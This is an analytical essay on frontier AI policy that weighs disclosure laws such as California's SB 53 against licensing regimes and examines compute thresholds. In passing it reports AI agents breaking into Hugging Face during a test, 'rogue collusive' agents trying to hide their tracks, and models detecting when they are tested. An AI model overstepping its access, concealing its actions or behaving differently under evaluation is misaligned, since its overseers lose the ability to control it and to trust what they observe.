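# Transparency and Ordinary Regulation versus Special Rules for Frontier AI

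## What the two approaches are and how they developed

Frontier AI regulation consists of enacted and proposed laws for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments disagree about how much power these laws should give them. Supporters of transparency and ordinary regulation want developers to disclose how they assess and reduce severe risks. They would otherwise rely on laws that already apply to everyone, such as consumer protection, liability and competition law, and on the regulators of particular sectors. Supporters of a frontier regime want governments to have special powers to license these developers, set binding safety standards, approve releases or order a shutdown. Three US states have enacted transparency laws for frontier developers since 2025, but Congress has enacted neither approach.

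The dispute raises questions about what each side proposes, what staff, expertise and access to the companies each proposal would need, and whether it could address catastrophic risk, the main reason given for treating frontier AI separately.

### Frontier models, training compute and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for special rules, defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

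The paper conceded that its own definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and a statute needs something easier to measure. As a starting point, the paper suggested training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and California sets its threshold at 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips would need about four months. Only a well-funded company can train a model at this scale, so the law does not apply to most of the software industry. Critics have attacked the threshold because training compute is only a rough proxy for danger.

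"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning in law than in conversation. The leading American definition comes from SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

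- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight of the model;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many harms. Ten thousand small frauds would not qualify, whatever their total cost, because no single incident is large enough. European rules cover more kinds of harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU's list of serious incidents includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment.

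A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Typically the company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests new models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, the framework lists safeguards the company should have in place before releasing the model or, in some frameworks, before using it widely inside the company (internal deployment). The large developers began writing these documents voluntarily, and twenty companies promised to do so in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Most of the laws that followed made parts of this practice compulsory.

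### Which instrument, and aimed at what

People who argue about "transparency versus regulation" tend to merge two choices that a legislature can make separately. One is which legal instrument to use. Under disclosure, a developer must give information to the public or a government but doesn't need anyone's approval to proceed. Under binding standards, the law sets requirements for the developer's conduct, and a regulator or court can act if the developer breaches them. Under permission, the developer must wait until an authority has approved the company, the training run or the release. These instruments differ in when the government can act. Under a pure disclosure rule, it may learn of a danger before a release but have no authority to stop the release.

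The other choice is what to target. A law can apply to models with certain properties, to certain kinds of companies, to particular uses such as medical diagnosis, or to AI in general. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), advocates of regulating uses want to leave developers free to experiment, while advocates of regulating models want to put the compliance burden on developers so that everyone else can use the technology as they see fit. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate large developers as companies, as American law does with banks and insurers. They add that this approach is compatible with requirements ranging from mild to stringent, which is good evidence that the choice of target is separate from the choice of instrument.

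Nearly every pairing has a real example, though several are only bills. In California, SB 243 requires chatbot platforms to label their bots, according to Georgetown MDI, a data institute at Georgetown University. An older California law requires developers to publish documentation about the training data of any generative AI system they offer to Californians, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*. At the federal level, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported a September 2026 bill under which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care that same month, which would oblige developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic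 risks. The table also includes two licensing proposals, one from 2023 and one from December 2026, which the history below covers.

| | Models | Developers | Uses | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | SB 53: a public report with each new frontier model (California, in force) | FTC-enforced disclosure by certain AI companies (US Senate bill, 2026) | SB 243: labels on chatbots (California) | Training-data documentation for generative AI (California) |
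| **Binding standards** | EU AI Act: risk assessment and mitigation for models from 10^25 FLOP | Duty of care (US Senate draft, 2026) | HB 1709 (Texas bill, 2025) | Negligence law: the general duty of reasonable care |
| **Permission** | MONITOR Act: approval before release (US Senate bill, 2026) | Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework (US Senate, 2023) | Food and Drug Administration review of medical devices that contain AI | None |

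The empty cell is unsurprising, since a permit requirement for all AI would cover even spam filters and chess programs. The cell beside it shows that ordinary regulation can be strict. A company needs an agency's authorisation before it can sell certain AI-based medical devices in the United States, and that rule did not arise from worries about frontier AI.

What people usually call a frontier regime is in the lower left of the table, where binding standards and permission apply to models and developers. Ordinary regulation fills most of the right-hand side. SB 53 fits neither area because it is both a special law for frontier AI and a transparency law. It applies only to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It makes these companies publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but gives the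 state no power to block a release. An analysis of the July 2025 version for the California State Assembly stressed that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain their approach.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, so the company's own promises become enforceable. The law therefore contains something close to a binding standard, although, unusually, the regulated company writes it. A politician who endorses SB 53 but rejects "special rules for frontier AI" has already accepted rules aimed at frontier developers, and is objecting to certain kinds of rules.

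### From licensing proposals to transparency laws

Proposals to require government permission for frontier models came first in the debate. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how governments might approve these models, lists the calls for licensing that followed the release of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, also asked the Senate for a licensing regime. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have made licences conditional on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

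In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave a fuller rationale, with three reasons why frontier models might need their own rules: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely available, and models can spread quickly to people who remove the safeguards. They proposed safety standards, disclosure to regulators and some way of ensuring compliance, possibly licences. Disclosure was therefore one part of a frontier regime. People began to see it as an alternative to stronger powers later, largely through events in California.

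In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and exercise reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In the passage of the veto message that CSIS quotes, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Although this objection was about which models the law covered, the successor bill kept the 10^26 threshold and changed what the law required of developers.

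Newsom also commissioned expert advice from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), which delivered its report in June 2025. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), traces the law's logic to that report. Policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies gain some ability to check the companies' claims. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

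New York's governor signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025, and Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. The Illinois law is the first in any state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

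CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law. This pattern is evidence of what legislatures would pass, but it leaves open whether the laws are adequate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which had campaigned for transparency legislation, wrote in June 2026 that such measures "are not enough" and had felt like all that was possible.

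### The return of stronger proposals in 2026

Amodei changed his emphasis after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* then proposed giving government the power to stop or discourage a model's release where the risk of catastrophe is significant. The Trump administration, which had opposed state AI laws, briefly considered a government review of models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary arrangement in which companies may give it early access to their models.

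Security incidents followed in the summer, including one in July in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff cited developers' loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents" as a reason to legislate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 15 that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. The Senate draft with the duty of care would also have let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court.

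On September 16 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a coalition of other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they argue that transparency will keep falling short unless Congress pairs it with binding federal standards. The signatories were mainly discussing voluntary arrangements, so the letter is weak evidence about how well legally required disclosure works. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October study of the three state laws, still calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

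The Senate negotiations had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). By early December three more bills had been proposed, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model's release, SAFE would add government-set safety standards, and FRONTIER would set no binding federal standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the transparency statutes could remain in force alongside federal rules.

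## The case for transparency and ordinary regulation

Supporters of disclosure and ordinary law make two independent arguments. The first is that nobody knows enough about frontier AI to write good binding rules yet, so governments should begin by making developers reveal what they know. The second is that, based on the history of technology, special powers over developers would probably do more harm than good.

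### The evidence argument

The first argument comes from the expert report that Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, borrow the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. The dilemma is the second step in their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

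1. Frontier AI may cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm, but present evidence cannot settle how likely this is or how soon it could happen.
2. Governments that write detailed rules now may choose the wrong ones, and governments that wait for proof may act too late.
3. Developers hold much of the missing evidence and publish little of it.
4. Making them disclose it, and letting outsiders check it, is cheap compared with regulating on a guess.
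5. Governments should therefore require disclosure and verification now, and use the results to decide whether they need stronger rules.

The first premise applies only to some harms. Scams and biased outputs are well documented. For biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, the evidence was growing but incomplete in 2025, and expert predictions of their timing ranged from a few months to several decades. On the third premise, Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers on how much they publish. On average, developers scored 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models after release.

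The fourth premise needs the most defending, because disclosure can expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. The authors respond that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, and that the industry is so secretive that it could publish far more before facing a real trade-off. They make an exception for specific vulnerabilities, which they say should be disclosed first to the people who can fix them.

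The report calls the resulting policy "trust but verify". Developers understand their own systems best, so a regulator should use their expertise. But they also have commercial reasons to present those systems favourably, and the report cites tobacco and oil companies that concealed their own research. Disclosure therefore has to come with independent evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Although opponents of stronger rules cite the report, it calls transparency alone "often insufficient".

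The report discusses path dependence, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones, as a reason to act early, though people also cite it for the claim that early rules become entrenched. The internet's designers wrote its protocols for a small, trusted community, and the security weaknesses remained after millions of strangers had joined. But a bad statute can be as hard to remove as a bad protocol. Disclosure has an advantage here because a government that changes its mind about what is dangerous can keep the information and change the rules.

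Fast capability growth is the main threat to this argument. If models improve more quickly than a government can collect evidence, debate it and legislate, the law will come too late even if the evidence arrives on time. The report's own history illustrates the problem. The draft appeared in March 2025, and the final version in June had to add that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the draft. In April, OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The report also notes that models can often detect when they are being tested, so even an honest developer may disclose results that understate the danger.

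Amodei offers a different version of the objection. He wrote in 2026 that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" within a few months, and his main example was the threat Mythos Preview posed to the financial sector and critical infrastructure. On this view, the evidence argument was sound in 2025 but no longer applies, because the evidence that was missing then is now available.

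Bommasani and colleagues partly answer this objection by counting simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparison as evidence, so governments need not wait for a disaster. They point out that people could predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. Accepting such evidence lowers the standard of proof and so saves time, but it can't guarantee that a legislature will have enough time to act between a warning and the harm. Anyone who uses the evidence argument to oppose licensing also has to assume there will be enough time. The argument for requiring disclosure now doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is more persuasive if the legislature decides in advance which findings would justify stronger powers.

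### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the second argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. "Normal" does not mean minor, since electricity and the internet are normal technologies in their sense. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that institutions will largely determine what it does to society. The essay is long and states a worldview, but its case on policy reduces to this:

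1. AI changes the economy only as organisations build products with it and rearrange their work around it, which takes decades.
2. People have many ways of controlling AI systems, and market pressure and regulation will lead organisations to use them.
3. A model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful, so the main defences against misuse belong at the point of attack.
4. Restricting access to powerful AI is hard to enforce, concentrates power in a few companies and leaves society dependent on one barrier.
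5. Governments should therefore build resilience, meaning society's capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it originates, and should avoid restricting who has the technology.

For the first premise, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods, building products that use them, and the spread of those products, which they call diffusion. They had examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

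The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, thinks these examples describe the wrong people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy specialised prediction tools, but in one survey 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking the hospital. The group's more serious point is that AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy offers no protection if AI begins to speed up AI development.

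Narayanan and Kapoor complain that most discussion of control considers only two extremes, training a model to behave well or having a person approve every action. Engineers in other fields use many methods between these. An auditor can test a system before deployment, and a circuit breaker can stop it when it crosses a set limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a system receives only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become too capable for its overseers to control, because the overseers will have AI too.

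*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, disputes this last claim with the history of chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, he argued for two decades that a human and a machine together could beat the machine alone. According to the critique, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case in which speed matters. The critique responds with protein structure prediction and theorem proving, where speed was not what held people back. The mathematics example has become stronger since the critique appeared, because AI solved several of the field's most famous open problems later in 2026. These examples weaken the assumption that a person with an AI assistant will always understand what another AI is doing. They don't refute the case for audits and circuit breakers, which work even if the overseer is not cleverer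 than the system.

### The policies they favour and reject

Narayanan and Kapoor reject "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. They support a good deal of other regulation, including transparency requirements. The table groups the main proposals in their 2025 essay. An open-weight model, which appears in two rows, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

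| Position | Policies | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt whatever AI turns out to be | Transparency for developers of high-stakes systems; incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers and researchers; more technical expertise in government; help for defenders to adopt AI | These help even if the authors are wrong about AI |
| Adopt cautiously | Open-weight releases; more competition; several regulators instead of one | These spread power and defences, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control |
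| Reject, with limited exceptions | Licences to build or distribute models; bans on open-weight models; removal of capabilities that have both harmful and beneficial uses | These centralise control and weaken resilience |

The first row is nearly the same as the California programme, and the two groups overlap. Narayanan reviewed a draft of the California report, whose lead writers included Rishi Bommasani. In November 2026 Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation together.

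Part of the case against licences is about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They regard forecasts of AI catastrophe as such beliefs, because forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate from. Paul Ohm, a legal scholar who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, thinks the most important effect of calling AI "normal" is to put the burden of proof on those who say that AI is unlike everything before it.

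Critics reply that a small chance of an enormous harm can justify action before there is proof. The essay responds to uncertainty by favouring robust policies, which remain useful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Transparency easily passes this test. Licensing fails it if AI is a normal technology, because it would entrench a few large companies for no good reason. But the middle row of the table also fails, as the essay acknowledges, because open releases could be disastrous if superintelligent AI is possible and hard to control. The test therefore supports the first row but gives no clear answer about the other two.

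Their best example of ordinary regulation further complicates their case because it involves licensing. They credit the safety record of self-driving cars partly to light regulation by several agencies, with the threat of losing a licence as a check on each company. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did lose its licence, and they think this was a large part of why it fell behind Waymo. So they accept that requiring permission can work when a regulator applies it to a particular use whose accidents are easy to see and attribute, but they object to requiring it for a general-purpose model.

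### Why the misuse argument does not need slow diffusion

In a follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan state outright that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A bank that adopts AI has to retrain its staff, satisfy its regulators and rewrite its procedures, but a criminal does not. Many readers take Narayanan and Kapoor to be saying that AI is safe because it spreads slowly, but they don't make that argument about misuse, and it would be a poor one.

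Their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, or whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a model to summarise an employee's public profile and then to write a friendly email. Neither request is malicious by itself, and the model has no information that distinguishes them from marketing work. A model strict enough to refuse them would be useless to honest customers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message, and defenders can use AI to improve them.

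Advocates of ordinary regulation have a real precedent in cybersecurity. Automated tools for finding software flaws have been "superhuman" for years, in that they search at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems and could fix the flaws they found. The advocates admit that the transition was rough. For a time, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

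It is much less clear that this history carries over to biology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk, because it requires no rogue AI, only a model that lowers the skill needed to design and make a pathogen. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill, and that governments can intervene at each of these steps. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These are good policies on any view of AI. But nobody can find and repair flaws in the human immune system before an attack, as a software company can with its code. If screening misses an order, the later defences are slower and more people die. Resilience in biology therefore depends heavily on a few early barriers, and Kapoor and Narayanan dislike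 that kind of dependence in nonproliferation.

### The exchange with Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the normal-technology view of AI's economic effects but disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about its risks. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, observed that three and a half years after ChatGPT's debut, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, as one would expect from an ordinary general-purpose technology. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his argument, AI differs from earlier inventions because it develops dangerous capabilities that its makers didn't anticipate, and this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

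Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replies to Thompson. He had not defined "extraordinary", so they propose three criteria. An intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal government through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these criteria it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. It also matters whether a less restrictive alternative, such as investing in resilience, would address the same risk.

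They then argue that restriction would take a great deal of effort and achieve little. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable only because bombs require enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The methods are well known, and by their estimate the capabilities of the best models become widely available within months. A government determined to stop that spread would have to control open-weight models, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of extraordinary action to say how far they would go. As a warning, they cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

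In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede more than their conclusion suggests. They accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time to prepare. They also describe export controls on chips as a modest intervention, although the 2025 essay listed export controls among the nonproliferation policies it opposed. If a few months' delay is valuable, the dispute is partly about how to obtain it and whether anyone will use it well.

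Fewer proposals also bear their three marks than one might expect. A licensing law that Congress debated and passed, with appeals to the courts, would not bypass normal government. The second mark fits misuse, where a criminal causes the harm with a tool the company supplied, but not the break-in at Hugging Face two months later, in which a developer's own agents did the damage during a test. A rule requiring that developer to contain its agents would restrict the party responsible.

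### Defences that nobody pays for

The most serious problem for resilience is that governments have mostly not paid for it, a point Kapoor and Narayanan raise themselves. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and protecting them requires money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies. They doubt that the US federal government is good at such work, and noted in May 2026 that it had not acted even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research. Restricting a few AI companies requires far fewer people to act, and it places the burden on the businesses that created the risk.

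They answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, because otherwise governments will end up taking extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. This is a sound recommendation but a weaker argument against restriction, because it compares what resilience could achieve with what nonproliferation would achieve in practice. A legislator has to choose between a restriction that will partly fail and funding for defences that may never pass. In slides that the World Bank has posted, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared society is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk.

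Ohm has a political explanation for the gap. He is sympathetic to the normal-technology view, but he wrote in Jotwell that Narayanan and Kapoor rely too heavily on resilience and say too little about the power of the companies. He thinks a small group of investors stands to profit from runaway AI, and that the law should address that cause directly. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power, which is one of their reasons for opposing licences. But their main remedies, competition and open models, don't by themselves make anyone pay to protect a hospital.

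Both sides can support more than one policy. Restricting a dangerous model for three months helps most if a government uses that time to strengthen likely targets, and very little if nobody does that work. Funding the work is therefore as serious a problem for supporters of a frontier regime as for their opponents.

### How the predictions fared by late 2026

The 2025 essay made two testable predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and that it would not do so at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says both "are already being falsified", a stronger claim than its evidence supports.

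The critique cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting but still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. The institute projected that models would match the best humans by mid-2027. The prediction is therefore in doubt, though matching them would not be a clear win for AI. The critique also cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponent, usually out-argued humans in one-on-one debates. However, a person loses nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, and the authors had excluded such tests in advance. Finally, the critique lists suicides that people have linked to chatbots. These involve the relevant kind of harm, but they offer no comparison with what a human manipulator could do.

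After the incidents of summer 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded three mistakes in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and evaluating a model, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. The first two mistakes weaken their original argument considerably, because it assumed that harm comes mainly from deployment and that market pressure would discourage companies from controlling AI carelessly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not a deployed product, and Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known methods would have stopped them.

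They also claim they were right to expect dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, with warnings. The rogue agents were discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. This is some evidence for gradual warning, but the sample is biased, because agents that hid their tracks well would not be on anyone's list of incidents.

Most of the disagreement is now about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" a break of this kind occurs. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing for it by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the first papers the agents produced. These rejections are evidence about complete papers by mid-2026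 agents, but weaker evidence about a developer whose researchers direct the work and give AI more and more of it, which could also speed up progress a great deal.

Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their policy recommendations along with their assessment. They now say that advances in AI agents may soon make widespread cyberattacks possible and that this warrants urgent action. They still prefer better control of AI systems to restrictions on access, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how those companies govern themselves, which they describe as a key way to "pace the frontier". If a legislature made those standards compulsory, however, the standards would become part of a frontier regime.

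## Which developers and models the rules cover

A company that trains AI models must be able to tell whether a disclosure law applies to it. Legislators have used or proposed five kinds of test: how much computation went into a model, how much its training cost, how much revenue the company has, whether an official body has designated the model, and what people use the system for.

### The five tests

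California, New York, Illinois and the EU mainly use training compute to decide which developers and models their rules cover. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and the developer's later changes, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a foundation model and intends to use that much compute, so it can have duties before it has a product. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain almost the same definition.

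The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Ten thousand chips that take four months to reach California's threshold would reach the EU's in about twelve days. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, but the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

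A cost test covers a model only if training it cost more than a set sum. Critics of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, warned that as computing became cheaper, a compute threshold alone would cover far more than frontier models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill's sponsors responded by limiting it to models whose computation cost at least $100 million. New York's RAISE Act also began with a $100 million test, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains. Lawmakers replaced it with a revenue test in amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

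Revenue determines which frontier developers have the heavier duties. All three states define a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised California's threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory counts as large if it belongs to a technology giant, but not merely because it has rich minority investors.

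A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework. Revenue alone never brings a company under these laws, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties unless it trains a frontier model.

Designation lets an official body add a model that falls below the numerical thresholds. The European Commission can decide that a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. None of the three state laws gives an agency this power. Designation makes the EU rules less likely to become outdated, but a developer can't be sure in advance that a model below the threshold will stay outside them.

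Tests based on use apply to anyone who uses AI for certain purposes. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to things like loans, healthcare or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

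### Three hypothetical developers

Suppose that three developers operate in all three states and offer their models in the EU:

- A large laboratory has $20 billion in revenue and trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- A start-up has $10 million in revenue and spends $300 million of its investors' money training a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- A biology firm has $5 million in revenue and spends less than $1 million on a model that designs viruses. It trains the model only on genetic data, with 10^23 FLOP.

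| Law | Thresholds | Laboratory | Start-up | Biology firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | Outside |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Same | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | Outside |
| SB 315 (Illinois, in stages from January 2027) | Same | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | Outside |
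| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Outside, unless the model counts as general-purpose |

The start-up's duties vary most between jurisdictions. Its model could be as dangerous as the laboratory's, but no American state would require it to publish a safety framework. New York would give the start-up lighter duties, but these have little force because the Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A $300 million training run would have put it well above the threshold in New York's original cost test. The EU makes no exception for low revenue, so the start-up would have to assess and reduce systemic risks there.

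The biology firm would stay outside the state laws even if legislators removed the compute threshold. Those laws cover only foundation models, which must have broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks, and the virus model has none of these. The Commission can likewise designate only general-purpose models. If the firm had instead fine-tuned a small chatbot on virology papers, the Commission could designate that model, but the state laws still would not apply.

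The result would hardly change if the large laboratory had built the virus model, because SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover its frontier models, and this model would not be one. The company would have heavier duties, but mostly for its other products.

### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4, on the assumption that more training would remain the main source of new capabilities. Nobody has found that models become dangerous at that level. In September 2024, about two weeks before the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending more computation on each question. OpenAI also released o1-mini, which was almost certainly below the threshold but outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Under SB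 53, computation used to change a model counts toward the threshold, but computation used to answer questions does not.

Developers can also get more capable models from the same amount of training. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warned that better algorithms and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, could make compute thresholds obsolete. By December 2026 this was affecting even the lower European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) judged that a newly trained model below that threshold could probably already beat larger models several months older.

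A fixed threshold can miss a small, dangerous model, and over time it also covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

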